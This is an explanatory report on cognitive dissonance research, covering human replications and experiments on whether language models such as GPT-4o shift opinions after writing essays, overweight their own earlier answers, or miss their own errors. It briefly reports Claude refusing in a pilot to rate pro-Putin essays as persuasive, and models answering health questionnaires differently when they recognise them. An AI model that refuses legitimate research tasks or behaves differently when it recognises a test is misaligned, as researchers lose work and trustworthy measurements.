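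The reminder made students feel much freer (d = 0.77), but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The difference in final support was d = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), and the difference in how much support changed was d = 0.02. The confidence intervals for both differences exclude the 0.20 that the study was designed to detect, and the 0.51 and 0.81 that two earlier reviews had estimated. Excluding students who refused to write or wrote the wrong kind of essay, as older studies usually did, did not change the conclusion.

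Students who freely argued for the increase, against their own view, ended up more favourable to it than students who wrote on a neutral topic (d = 0.26), and their attitudes had moved further since the earlier survey (d = 0.31). In *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science that this tends to support the theory's core hypothesis.

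The result supports self-persuasion at least as well. The students who argued for higher fees contradicted themselves, but they also spent up to five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees, and the neutral group did neither. The firefighter students had also held a belief more firmly after writing an explanation of it, though they weren't contradicting anything. The result fits Bem's theory less well, because people should infer less about their own attitudes from an essay they were ordered to write than from one they wrote freely. It is also somewhat difficult for Festinger's original version to explain, because an order is a reason for writing, so it adds to C and should have reduced the dissonance, although the theory doesn't say by how much.

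The discomfort ratings are the best evidence that more than persuasion was involved. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable (d = 0.22) and more conflicted (d = 0.58) than the neutral group. If discomfort drove the change in attitude, the most uncomfortable students might be expected to change most, but they were the least favourable to the fee increase. This doesn't rule out dissonance. Strong opponents of higher fees may have hated writing the essay and also been the least likely to change their minds, and students who had changed their minds may have remembered the task as less unpleasant. Vaidis and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate these possibilities.

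### Was there enough of a difference in choice?

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, objected that the students who received an order still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. Those students may also have felt free enough to experience dissonance, which would mean the study had no proper low-choice group. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, therefore reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling instead of by the instructions they received. Among those who wrote against their own view, only students who felt free had shifted their attitudes toward the essay's position.

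Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that this is a correlation, which could arise without dissonance. A student with strong opinions about fees may both feel pushed into writing and refuse to change their mind. The correlation was reversed in the neutral group, which dissonance theory does not explain. Students also rated their freedom after giving their attitude, so those who had come to support higher fees may have found it easier to think of the essay as voluntary. Students in the low-choice group reported moderate freedom, but nine earlier studies had found even more in their low-choice groups and were still presented as support for dissonance.

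Sleegers and colleagues tested one procedure and do not claim to have disproved cognitive dissonance theory. Critics can point to limitations in any study, but Sleegers and colleagues argue that explanations thought up after an experiment fails deserve less weight than the failure itself. For example, the participants wore masks because of COVID-19, but probably no one would have complained about this if the experiment had worked. The theory also becomes very hard to refute if its defenders can always suggest another way that people might have reduced their dissonance.

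They then examined the existing evidence. In 104 studies of this kind, the median group size was 13.5. Apart from their own study, the largest average group size was 70, although reliably detecting a typical effect in social psychology takes 86 people per group. None of the earlier studies had a preregistered analysis. With 13 or 14 people per group, two averages must differ by roughly 0.8 standard deviations for the difference to be significant in a standard test. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects from such small studies will be large whether the true effect is large, small or zero.

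### Choosing between two similar things

The free-choice experiment, another classic, has a flaw that larger samples can't fix. In this procedure, which Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Ratings usually rise for the chosen object and fall for the rejected one. Dissonance researchers took this to mean that people justify their choice by changing what they like, a form of choice-supportive bias.

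Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the same pattern appears when nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone rates two posters 5, but ratings are slightly imprecise and their true liking is 5.5 for one and 4.5 for the other. They will tend to choose the one they prefer, and their second ratings will average 5.5 and 4.5, so the posters seem to have moved a point apart. The choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings missed. Chen and Risen proved this mathematically, then had some people rank the objects twice before choosing. The objects they later chose had already risen between the two rankings, when there was no choice to justify.

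This undermines decades of published results, including most comparisons of dissonance between cultures. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is a plan to retest cultural differences with the data from the 39 laboratories. The effect may still be real. In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled experiments that avoid the flaw and still found that choosing shifts preferences.

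### The flood that did not come

The best-known story about dissonance comes from outside the laboratory. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens had warned her of a flood on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group undercover. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that members who had previously avoided publicity doubled down when the flood did not come and began seeking converts.

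Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed, and found that the group had been recruiting all along. Charles Laughead, Martin's leading follower, had written to publishers months before the date, and the notes describe "a vigorous attempt to sell" the prophecy to visiting teenagers. The book also treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. A cemetery plot salesman who called in early December heard the prophecy explained for over an hour, yet the book presents this period as one of little recruiting. An air force sergeant received a similar lecture on December 18, after a first rescue had failed to arrive, and the book cites this as an example of energetic recruiting.

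The researchers had also interfered. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he told Laughead that he was losing faith and begged for help. Laughead replied with a speech that included the words "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin had not yet written the message saying that the group's goodness had cancelled the flood. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

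Kelly concludes that the members soon abandoned the prophecy. The evidence is strong on recruiting, since the group broke up and Martin never defended the prediction in her many later writings. It is less clear that Martin admitted a mistake. She told a magazine editor that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Reinterpreting a prediction so that it never quite failed is one way people could reduce dissonance. Martin and Laughead also went on believing in messages from aliens. The historian Aaron Gulyas made a similar point to The Debrief, and doubted that flaws in the study undermine the concept of dissonance as much as Kelly thinks.

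### What a careful reader may still believe

It is reasonable to believe that arguing against one's own opinion is uncomfortable and shifts the opinion slightly. In the 39 laboratories, the shift was about half a point larger than after a neutral essay, on a nine-point scale, and the students remained firmly opposed to higher fees. Experiments that avoid the flaw Chen and Risen identified also give some support to the claim that people adjust their preferences to fit their choices.

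Whether discomfort causes these attitude changes is still unknown. Buttlar and colleagues think other procedures may answer the question better. One is induced hypocrisy. Another is studying how people reconcile loving animals with eating them, and this research has already passed one registered replication. They also want researchers to measure discomfort directly instead of inferring it from a change of attitude.

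The evidence no longer justifies the claim, taught in textbooks for decades, that people change their minds more when they choose to argue the other side than when they are told to. When 39 laboratories tested for this effect of free choice in people, they did not find it. A language model that showed the effect would therefore differ from the people in those tests.

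## The dissonance experiment run on GPT-4o

At least one language model has shown the free-choice effect that the 39 laboratories could not find in people. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write essays about Vladimir Putin and then asked for its opinion of him. Its opinion moved towards the side it had argued, and moved further when it had ostensibly chosen that side. They concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of the human sense of self. Eddie Harmon-Jones, one of the co-authors, had also criticised the 39-laboratory study.

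### Essays for and against Putin

Each conversation opened with a request for an essay of about 600 words on whether Putin is a good or a bad leader, supposedly as material for a future study. The researchers told the model it could "freely choose" its side, but that they already had a few essays against Putin and needed more in favour, or the reverse. Experimenters similarly give human participants a sense of choice while steering nearly all of them to the same essay. In control conversations, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution (the bell curve) instead.

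The researchers then announced an unrelated task. They told the model not to base its answers on the essay and to give its "true perceptions" of Putin, so that it would be less likely to flatter a user who seemed to admire him. GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership, impact on Russia, economic policy and vision on seven-point scales. The researchers asked each question directly after the essay, by editing an earlier message and running the conversation again from there, so that no rating could influence another. GPT-4o's ratings varied between days and between accounts. To spread this variation evenly, the researchers ran one conversation of each kind on the same account on the same day.

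Study 1 had 150 conversations, 50 in each condition. Compared with the control group, GPT-4o rated Putin much higher after writing a favourable essay (d = 2.16) and much lower after writing a hostile one (d = 1.80). Occasionally its verbal rating didn't match its number. For example, it might call Putin a "slightly to somewhat bad" leader, which is 2.5 on the scale, but write 3.5. The researchers had not planned for this, so they scored both versions and averaged them.

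Lehr and colleagues describe these effects as far larger than those in human experiments, but Cohen's d exaggerates the contrast. It divides the difference between groups by the spread of the ratings, and 50 conversations with one model vary much less than 50 people do. The control ratings in their first pilot study had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, compared with roughly 1.8 points on a nine-point scale for the students in the 39 laboratories. Raw points give a fairer comparison. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after freely writing a favourable essay than after a hostile one, and his impact on Russia two points higher. If each essay accounts for half of the gap, the model moved two to three times as far as the students did relative to the length of the scale, compared with about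 eight times as far by Cohen's d.

Calling this dissonance is also a problem because GPT-4o had no strong view to argue against, unlike the students, who strongly opposed higher fees. In the pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 3.98 on average after the neutral essay, on a scale where 4 means "neither good nor bad". Neither the pro-Putin nor the anti-Putin essay contradicted that rating very sharply.

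### Free choice and orders

A simple explanation for Study 1 is that a favourable rating is a more likely continuation after 600 words of praise for Putin. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect and originally expected to find nothing else. Lehr told Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, that the team almost left choice out of its early pilots because the idea seemed too far-fetched. They reasoned that praise in the context window should have the same influence whether or not the model had chosen to write it.

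Study 2 tested this in 900 conversations, 150 of each kind. Half repeated the free-choice request. In the other half, the researchers wrote that the model "must" produce a particular essay and added "I insist". The table gives the average ratings of Putin, measured in standard deviations from the average of all the conversations.

| Essay | Ordered | Free to choose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
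| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 | +0.395 |
| On the normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 | +0.105 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 | −0.168 |

Choice made the ratings more favourable after favourable essays (d = 0.98) and more hostile after hostile ones (d = 0.25). The second result is weak. It is statistically significant for the averaged scores (p = 0.03) and the verbal scores (p = 0.015), but not for the numbers GPT-4o gave (p = 0.07).

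Lehr and colleagues attribute the weakness to free choice also seeming to make ratings of Putin slightly more favourable regardless of the essay. Subtracting the rise of 0.105 that followed the neutral essay leaves an effect of 0.29 for favourable essays and 0.27 for hostile ones. Using statistical models that make the same comparison with the neutral essay, they found a significant effect of choice in both directions, whichever version of the scores they used.

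Even so, most of the movement didn't depend on choice. Ratings moved about three quarters as far from the neutral-essay baseline after an ordered essay as after a freely chosen one. Lehr and colleagues accept that context window effects may explain the movement that didn't depend on choice.

Perhaps GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice. To check, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for the author's apparent opinion of Putin, positivity, clarity, and how satisfying the argument would be to a reader who already agreed. They had meant to ask how persuasive each essay was, but in a pilot Claude consistently refused to rate the favourable essays as persuasive. The differences in quality were small, and some were in the opposite direction from what this explanation would require. For example, the freely chosen hostile essays were slightly less hostile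 than the ordered ones. Choice had widened the gap between GPT-4o's ratings after favourable and hostile essays by 0.56, and adjusting for all four qualities reduced this only to 0.53. The four ratings could still miss other differences between the essays, so a cleaner check would be to insert the same essay into conversations with and without a choice.

A harder problem is that the two requests differ in more than choice. The free-choice request mentions both sides and explains why the researchers want one of them, while the order is blunt and repetitive. One pair of requests can't show which of these differences mattered. Lehr and colleagues also ran 12 pilot studies. Most supported their result, but a few did not clearly do so, particularly those with weaker versions of the choice instruction. In the first pilot, choice had a large effect after hostile essays and none after favourable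 ones, which is nearly the opposite of Study 2. Harvard also reports that the result held for essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, but changing the leader doesn't solve the problem if the rest of the request stays the same.

### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argue that the results can be explained without assuming that GPT-4o has a self. They ran Study 1 three more times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some conversations and the user supplying it in others. They did this first in the chat interface, then through the interface that programmers use, and finally with the entire exchange in one message that labelled who wrote each part. The ratings followed the direction of the essay every time, whoever had written it.

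This is good evidence about Study 1. If someone else's essay also changes the ratings, the change doesn't show that the model was reconciling its opinion with its own behaviour. Lehr and colleagues had largely allowed for that. Their case rests on the choice effect in Study 2, which Cummins and colleagues did not rerun. They offer no data against it, but point out that everything a model writes depends on its context window and that small changes of wording can alter its output dramatically, so the choice effect may be another example of this.

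Cummins and colleagues go too far when they claim that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. The labels for conversational roles are part of the model's input, so they can affect its output. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the model's extra reluctance to change an earlier answer disappeared when the researchers credited the answer to another model. GPT-4o's ratings might likewise move further after its own essay than after a user's, even though both move them.

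In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge of anthropomorphism because they had written that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and that their results don't indicate sentience. They also offer new data that they say invalidate the evidence in the letter. To support the claim about a self, new data would have to show that the model's own essay influences it more than an identical essay from the user, or that the choice effect survives many different wordings, though neither result would show that the model feels discomfort.

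Daryl Bem's theory suggests a reading between the two positions, although neither side proposes it. A program that predicts the next words of a conversation is in a similar position to Bem's outside observers, who had only a description of what someone had done and why. If the conversation shows an assistant that could have written either essay and wrote the favourable one, a favourable opinion is a more natural continuation than it would be after "I insist". This would produce a choice effect, and the only "self" involved would be the assistant character in the conversation.

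### The textbook explanation

Lehr told Harvard that, unlike biases about social groups, dissonance isn't known to be embedded in language, and "Nothing in the literature says this should be happening." But GPT-4o almost certainly learned from many textbook accounts of the free-choice effect, and Lehr and colleagues modelled their request on typical instructions from those experiments. The model may have recognised the situation, or at least the pattern, and continued it as the published accounts do, though this is an inference. Lehr and colleagues argue more broadly that the tendency must be at least partly rooted in human language.

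The comparison with people supports the inference that GPT-4o learned the pattern from written accounts of dissonance research. Choice made no difference in the replication across 39 laboratories, so if GPT-4o had picked up the habit from how people behave, choice should have made no difference to it either. Its results look more like the textbook account, in which choice matters. The replication came out in 2024, the year Lehr and colleagues ran their conversations, so it can have had little influence on GPT-4o's training compared with decades of earlier reports.

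However, the textbook account predicts that people given no choice will barely change their attitudes, and GPT-4o changed a great deal in that condition. Lehr and colleagues call this atypical of human research, although the 39 laboratories found the same pattern. Recall of the textbook account could therefore explain the additional change when GPT-4o was given a choice, but the rest needs another explanation, such as the influence of earlier text in the context window.

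Models sometimes answer differently when they can recognise a test. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, the reasoning model o1 gave answers that indicated hazardous drinking on the AUDIT questionnaire, but its scores were lower when the questionnaire was recognisable. The GPT-4o models' answers changed little on AUDIT but a lot on mental-health questionnaires, so researchers cannot correct for recognition by subtracting a fixed amount.

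An experiment could separate the textbook explanation from its rivals. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) is a useful starting point because its materials are invented, so no model can have read about them. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B read about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. Half of the sessions described people as preferring Tenits and half as preferring Tanas, and the researchers tested whether the models adopted the preference, even when it cost them money. An adapted version could have a model read an invented finding about choice and attitude change before it writes its essay. The table shows what each explanation seems to predict for this and two other changes, but these predictions are inferences rather than results.

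| Change to the experiment | If the model recalls the textbook | If the wording is responsible | If the model tends to side with its own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise it, for example as a request for a product review | Choice effect shrinks | Effect depends on the new wording | Effect remains |
| Express "choice" and "order" in dozens of ways | Effect remains where the set-up is recognisable | Effect varies and may reverse | Effect remains |
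| First show a report that orders change minds more than choice does | Effect shrinks or reverses | Little change | Effect remains |

The third test is the weakest by itself, since a model may go along with a report simply because the report is in its context window, whatever the model learned in training.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the choice experiment on a model newer than GPT-4o. Lehr told Dolan it was an open question whether other models would show the effect. Results on a different bias suggest that it could be smaller in newer models. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, GPT-4o rated guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last instead of first. GPT-5.2 did too, but the difference was much smaller.

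There is also some evidence against a general drive towards consistency. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a LessWrong post, describes tests in which models received a self-contradictory identity in their system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Models could stably prefer that identity even when offered a coherent one. The pattern was weaker but still present in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Preferring an identity is a different task from rating a politician, so these tests don't directly contradict the Putin result.

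### Simulated people with a theory built in

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play the participants in classic experiments. Each simulated person had a personality, memories and a reason for signing up, and Google's Gemma 2 wrote what they did. Before each action, the program made the model work through a series of questions based on one theory:

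- The Festinger version listed the person's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, looked for contradictions among them, and chose a way to resolve any that mattered.
- The Aronson version did the same, but counted only contradictions that threatened the person's view of themselves as moral or competent.
- The Bem version asked what kind of person this was, what kind of situation they were in, and what such a person would do.

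A "minimal" version had no such questions. The experiments included a choice between two household products, the boring peg task with payments of $5 or $200, and a study in which participants expected to have to eat a dead earthworm.

The versions based on the three theories reproduced the classic results, but the minimal version didn't. After a hard choice between similar products, the chosen product's rating rose by 1.18 points on an eight-point scale in the Festinger version, 1.55 in the Aronson version and 1.45 in the Bem version. It rose by only 0.20 in the minimal version, compared with 0.86 in the original 1956 experiment.

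Since all three theories succeeded, the simulations can't show which is true of people. Matyas and colleagues also adjusted the program repeatedly until the known effects appeared, and they treat this tuning as part of their method. For example, starting every participant's day in the same café clashed with some personalities and caused unintended dissonance. The Festinger version included an instruction that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it, which is close to the result the experiment is supposed to produce.

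One trace also shows how loosely the theory constrains the outcome. A participant called Priya found the pegs boring and agreed to tell the next participant otherwise for $5. The program's resolution was that $5 was reasonable for a quick favour. That reduces the dissonance, but Festinger and Carlsmith measured a change in how enjoyable the task seemed.

The minimal version, which left out the extra questions, is relevant to the textbook explanation. Gemma 2 was presumably also trained on accounts of these experiments, yet it barely reproduced the product result in this version. Training on accounts of an experiment is therefore not always enough to make a model reproduce its result. The comparison with GPT-4o is imperfect, because Gemma 2 was describing a fictional person and had not first written 600 words in favour of one of the products.

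### Conflicting evidence about health

Some researchers use "cognitive dissonance" more loosely. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) applies it to models' handling of contradictory prompts. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, use it for the conflict between a model's earlier answer and new evidence. Neither use involves acting against an opinion, so the papers' experiments are closer to tests of belief perseverance than to Festinger's experiments.

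Qi and Lerman asked four models how far they agreed with 12 health claims, on a seven-point scale. Each model then wrote a statement contradicting its own position. The researchers presented this statement as the finding of a study, with four levels of evidence from a small pilot to a large randomised trial. They attributed it to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and asked for the model's position again. Their measure of persuasion is:

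trust elasticity = points moved towards the new statement / (source level × evidence level)

A model that moves two points because of a small pilot study from the World Health Organization scores 2 / (4 × 1) = 0.5. If the same organisation cites a large trial, the same movement scores 2 / (4 × 4) = 0.125. A negative score would mean that the evidence had backfired. The averages were:

| Model | Clearly false claims | Overstated claims | Claims in absolute terms |
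|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Qi and Lerman found no consistent backfire, which agrees with the large studies of people. They describe all four models as immune on the clearly false claims because the scores are near zero. This is a favorable reading of Llama's score of 0.26, which could mean a shift of about one point on a seven-point scale towards a falsehood. A model that moved exactly one point in all 16 combinations of source and evidence would average 0.27.

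Movement on the other claims may be an improvement, since a model that has endorsed something in absolute terms is often right to retreat to a moderate position. The measure can't distinguish good revisions from bad ones, and its formula gives the highest scores to models that change their positions a lot on poor evidence.

Qi and Lerman also looked for signs of uncertainty inside the two open-weight models. In Qwen, how much the model moved correlated with the gap between its stated confidence and the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. In Llama, it correlated with how much the spread of those probabilities changed. Both correlations were below 0.2, so each measure accounts for less than 4% of the variation.

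In every trial, the second prompt also reminded the model of its original position. The experiment therefore can't show how much of a model's resistance came from seeing its own earlier answer.

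## Why a model's own earlier answer weighs on its next one

A chatbot adds each token it writes to its context window, so the start of an answer influences the rest. Suppose a user asks a yes-or-no question and the model gives "yes" a probability of 55% and "no" 45%. If the chatbot picks "yes", the context window contains the word "yes" but no record of how close the choice was. The model then usually explains why the answer is yes, because explanations in the text it learned from nearly always agree with the answers they follow.

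When the user replies, the earlier answer is still in the conversation the model reads, labeled as the model's own. It could influence the next reply just by being there, or because of the label. Researchers can separate the two effects by hiding the answer or changing the label.

### Explanations that follow a wrong answer

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this problem, examines false explanations. In one example, GPT-4 was asked whether 9677 is prime. It said no, and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. In fact 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 said that 13 is not a factor of 9677, so its first mistake had apparently led it to a second one that it would not otherwise have made.

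The researchers wrote 1,500 questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Answering these takes several steps, but GPT-4 opened with "yes" or "no" about 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98%, so the models usually committed to an answer before doing the work. GPT-4 got 17% of the questions right and ChatGPT 40%. The researchers then took the false claims from the models' explanations and asked the same model about each claim in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims, and GPT-4 87%.

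The correct reply in all of these checks was "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would seem to recognise more mistakes than it did. Some replies do show knowledge, though. GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately, it said Hale's college was Bowdoin.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question makes the models reason before they answer. With this prompt they made no errors on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers included a claim it could recognise as false, often because an error in an early step affected the later ones.

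Many models now reason before they answer, so they are less likely to commit to an answer in the first word. But errors can still build on each other within a long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measures how many times more often a claim is unsupported when the previous claim was unsupported than when it was supported. This ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models got larger. Part of this is due to the topic, since a model that knows little about a subject will make several mistakes in a row. Among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the ratio rose only from 1.08 to 1.71. Even a mixed answer may cover a part of the topic that the model knows and a part that it doesn't, so these figures could still overstate how much one error leads to the next. They also don't mean that larger models make more errors overall, because the ratio compares each model only with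 itself.

### Hiding the earlier answer

To measure the influence of an earlier answer directly, researchers have to remove it. Kumaran and colleagues did this in the experiment on the latitudes of cities, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in which an invented adviser comments on the model's first answer. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google. It answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 versions of the experiment, which varied whether the model could see its first answer, whether the adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no opinion, and how accurate the adviser supposedly was.

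Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the researchers hid its first answer and in 13.1% when they left it visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. With the answer visible and no advice, Gemma never changed it.

Some of this difference is harmless. The program picks answers partly at random, so a model that is 75% sure of B will sometimes say A the second time, and seeing its first answer may keep it consistent. The confidence ratings are better evidence of an error. When Gemma got no advice, its final confidence was almost exactly right on average if its first answer was hidden, but 21 points too high if that answer was visible.

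The researchers tested three explanations for this. One was that Gemma copied its first answer without rereading the question. To check, they gave it an easier task, deciding which of two two-digit numbers was even, and in some trials replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own answers, so it was evidently rereading the question. It kept about a quarter of the planted errors even on this easy task, though the figures are averages over every kind of advice, so the adviser may be responsible for some of them.

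Another possible explanation was that models give more weight to anything in the context window than to what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of their latitudes in the context window. Both the facts and the model's earlier answer were then in the context window, but the bias was about as large as before. Gemma changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when it couldn't see its first answer and 17.2% when it could.

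The third explanation was that the answer mattered because it was Gemma's own. When the researchers attributed it to another model of similar size, Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a reliable difference. This is the most direct evidence that ownership matters. However, the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown. That statement alone could have reduced the answer's weight, because Gemma may have had some information about its own accuracy.

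### Stubborn and easily swayed

The same model also gave too much weight to disagreement. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer and the adviser disagreed, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires. When the adviser agreed, it moved 1.10 times as far, which is close to ideal. The next table shows how confident Gemma had to be to keep its hidden answer more than half the time, compared with an ideal reasoner.

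| Accuracy of the adviser who disagreed | Confidence above which an ideal reasoner keeps its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually followed even an adviser who was right only half the time, unless it was at least 77% sure of its answer.

The example from the start of this report, in which a model is 75% sure of B and an adviser with 70% accuracy says A, illustrates how the two errors combine. An ideal reasoner's confidence in B falls by about 19 points, to 56%. If the answer is hidden, a fall 2.58 times as large takes confidence down to about 27%, and the model switches to A. If the answer is visible, confidence gets a boost of about 21 points, and the disagreement then reduces it by about twice the ideal amount:

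75 + 21 − (2.0 × 18.75) = 58.5%

The model keeps B, and its confidence is close to the ideal 56% because the two errors nearly cancel. This calculation applies averages to a single case, so it is only an illustration. In the trials with disagreement, Gemma's confidence was 30 points too low on average when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible.

Whether a model seems stubborn or weak therefore depends on which error is larger in a given conversation. The balance also differs between models, as these results from trials with a disagreeing adviser show.

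| Model | Changed a hidden answer | Changed a visible answer | Size of the reaction when the answer was hidden (ideal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | No data |

When the adviser disagreed, GPT-4o usually dropped its earlier answer, and did so almost as often when it could see that answer as when the answer was hidden. But without advice, it changed 35.2% of hidden answers and only 0.7% of visible ones.

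Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the overreaction to disagreement may come from training on human ratings, which can reward deference. Flattery alone doesn't explain the results well, because it should also make models overreact to agreement, and these models barely did. The researchers instead propose a general oversensitivity to contradiction combined with a bias towards the model's own answers when they are visible. A statistical model with both effects, fitted to factual questions, also predicted Gemma's behaviour on mathematics problems.

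### The same answer under two labels

If ownership raises confidence, a model should rate the same answer higher as its own than as somebody else's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six open-weight models with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They put each of the four options either in the model's reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to the word "true", a percentage, and a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

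Averaged over the six models, confidence was higher for the model's "own" answers by 16, 18 and 27 points respectively. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. The question's wording also changed slightly, at least in the percentage version, which used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. This may account for part of the gap.

Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals were between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, for answers labelled as the user's, and between 198% and 315% for answers labelled as the model's.

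Some extra confidence would make sense if the answers really were the model's, because a model that gets 70% of the questions right should think an option it has chosen is more likely to be correct than one picked at random. But the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so the label was misleading for at least three of them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think the models treat the label as a sign that they must have been confident, since otherwise they would have given another answer. Kumaran and colleagues similarly suggest that models use a visible answer as a substitute for the evidence that produced it. Both ideas resemble Daryl Bem's theory that people infer their attitudes from what they have done.

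On this view, the mistake is counting the same evidence twice. The model still has the question and the information it used to answer the first time. Its earlier answer came from that information, so it should add little evidence.

The remedy is to show the model its own answer in a user's message and then ask how confident it is. On MMLU, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 10 to 26 points, depending on the measure. The benefit was generally smaller on three other tests, which covered mathematics, common misconceptions and questions without listed options, and for some models it was close to zero. The method requires no retraining, but much overconfidence remains, with confidence totals of 135% or more. Most of the overconfidence has other sources. When the researchers read confidence directly from the probabilities of the answers, post-training added 13 points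 to the average gap, and the chat format added only about 3.

Results for language-model agents suggest that the circumstances of the choice also matter. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that agents' bias towards their own choices varied greatly with the prompt and with how much of the earlier context remained. The bias increased when the agents perceived that they were in control, much as GPT-4o's opinion of Putin moved further after an essay it had ostensibly chosen to write. The bias may be weaker in larger models, and certain agents did better than people on similar evaluation tasks despite it.

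### The self-correction blind spot

Labeling text as the model's or the user's can also affect whether the model corrects a plain mistake. The simplest example in *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) is a request for the answer to 1 + 1, followed by a planted statement that the answer is 3. When the statement was in the model's own reply, the model ended its turn without correcting it, but when the statement was in the user's message, the model explained that the answer is 2.

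Tsui measures the difference with this formula:

blind spot = 1 − (share of correct final answers when the error is in the model's reply) / (share of correct final answers when the error is in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 20% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot score is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A score of 0 means the model recovers equally often wherever the error appears. The score is also set to 0 if the model never recovers from the error in the user's message, since it may not know the answer.

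The test has three sets of questions: 286 trivial ones with an obviously wrong answer, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted error in the reasoning, and 448 problems with real errors from model-written solutions. Across 14 open-weight models that don't reason before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Among commercial models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. It was also large on logic puzzles and object-tracking tasks, averaging 62.8%.

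The two versions of each question differ in more than who seems to have made the error. When the error is in the model's reply, the model is in the middle of its turn, and the most natural thing to do after "The answer is 3" may be to stop. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new turn, and a user who writes down an answer seems to be asking for a check. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of role from that of position, and limits the claims to conversational role rather than authorship.

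**Inside the network.** Tsui also looked for the effect in the internal activity of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At any point in a text, this activity is a long list of numbers. Tsui recorded it at the last token of each error, in both positions, and averaged the difference:

role direction = average of (activity when the error is the model's − activity when it is the user's)

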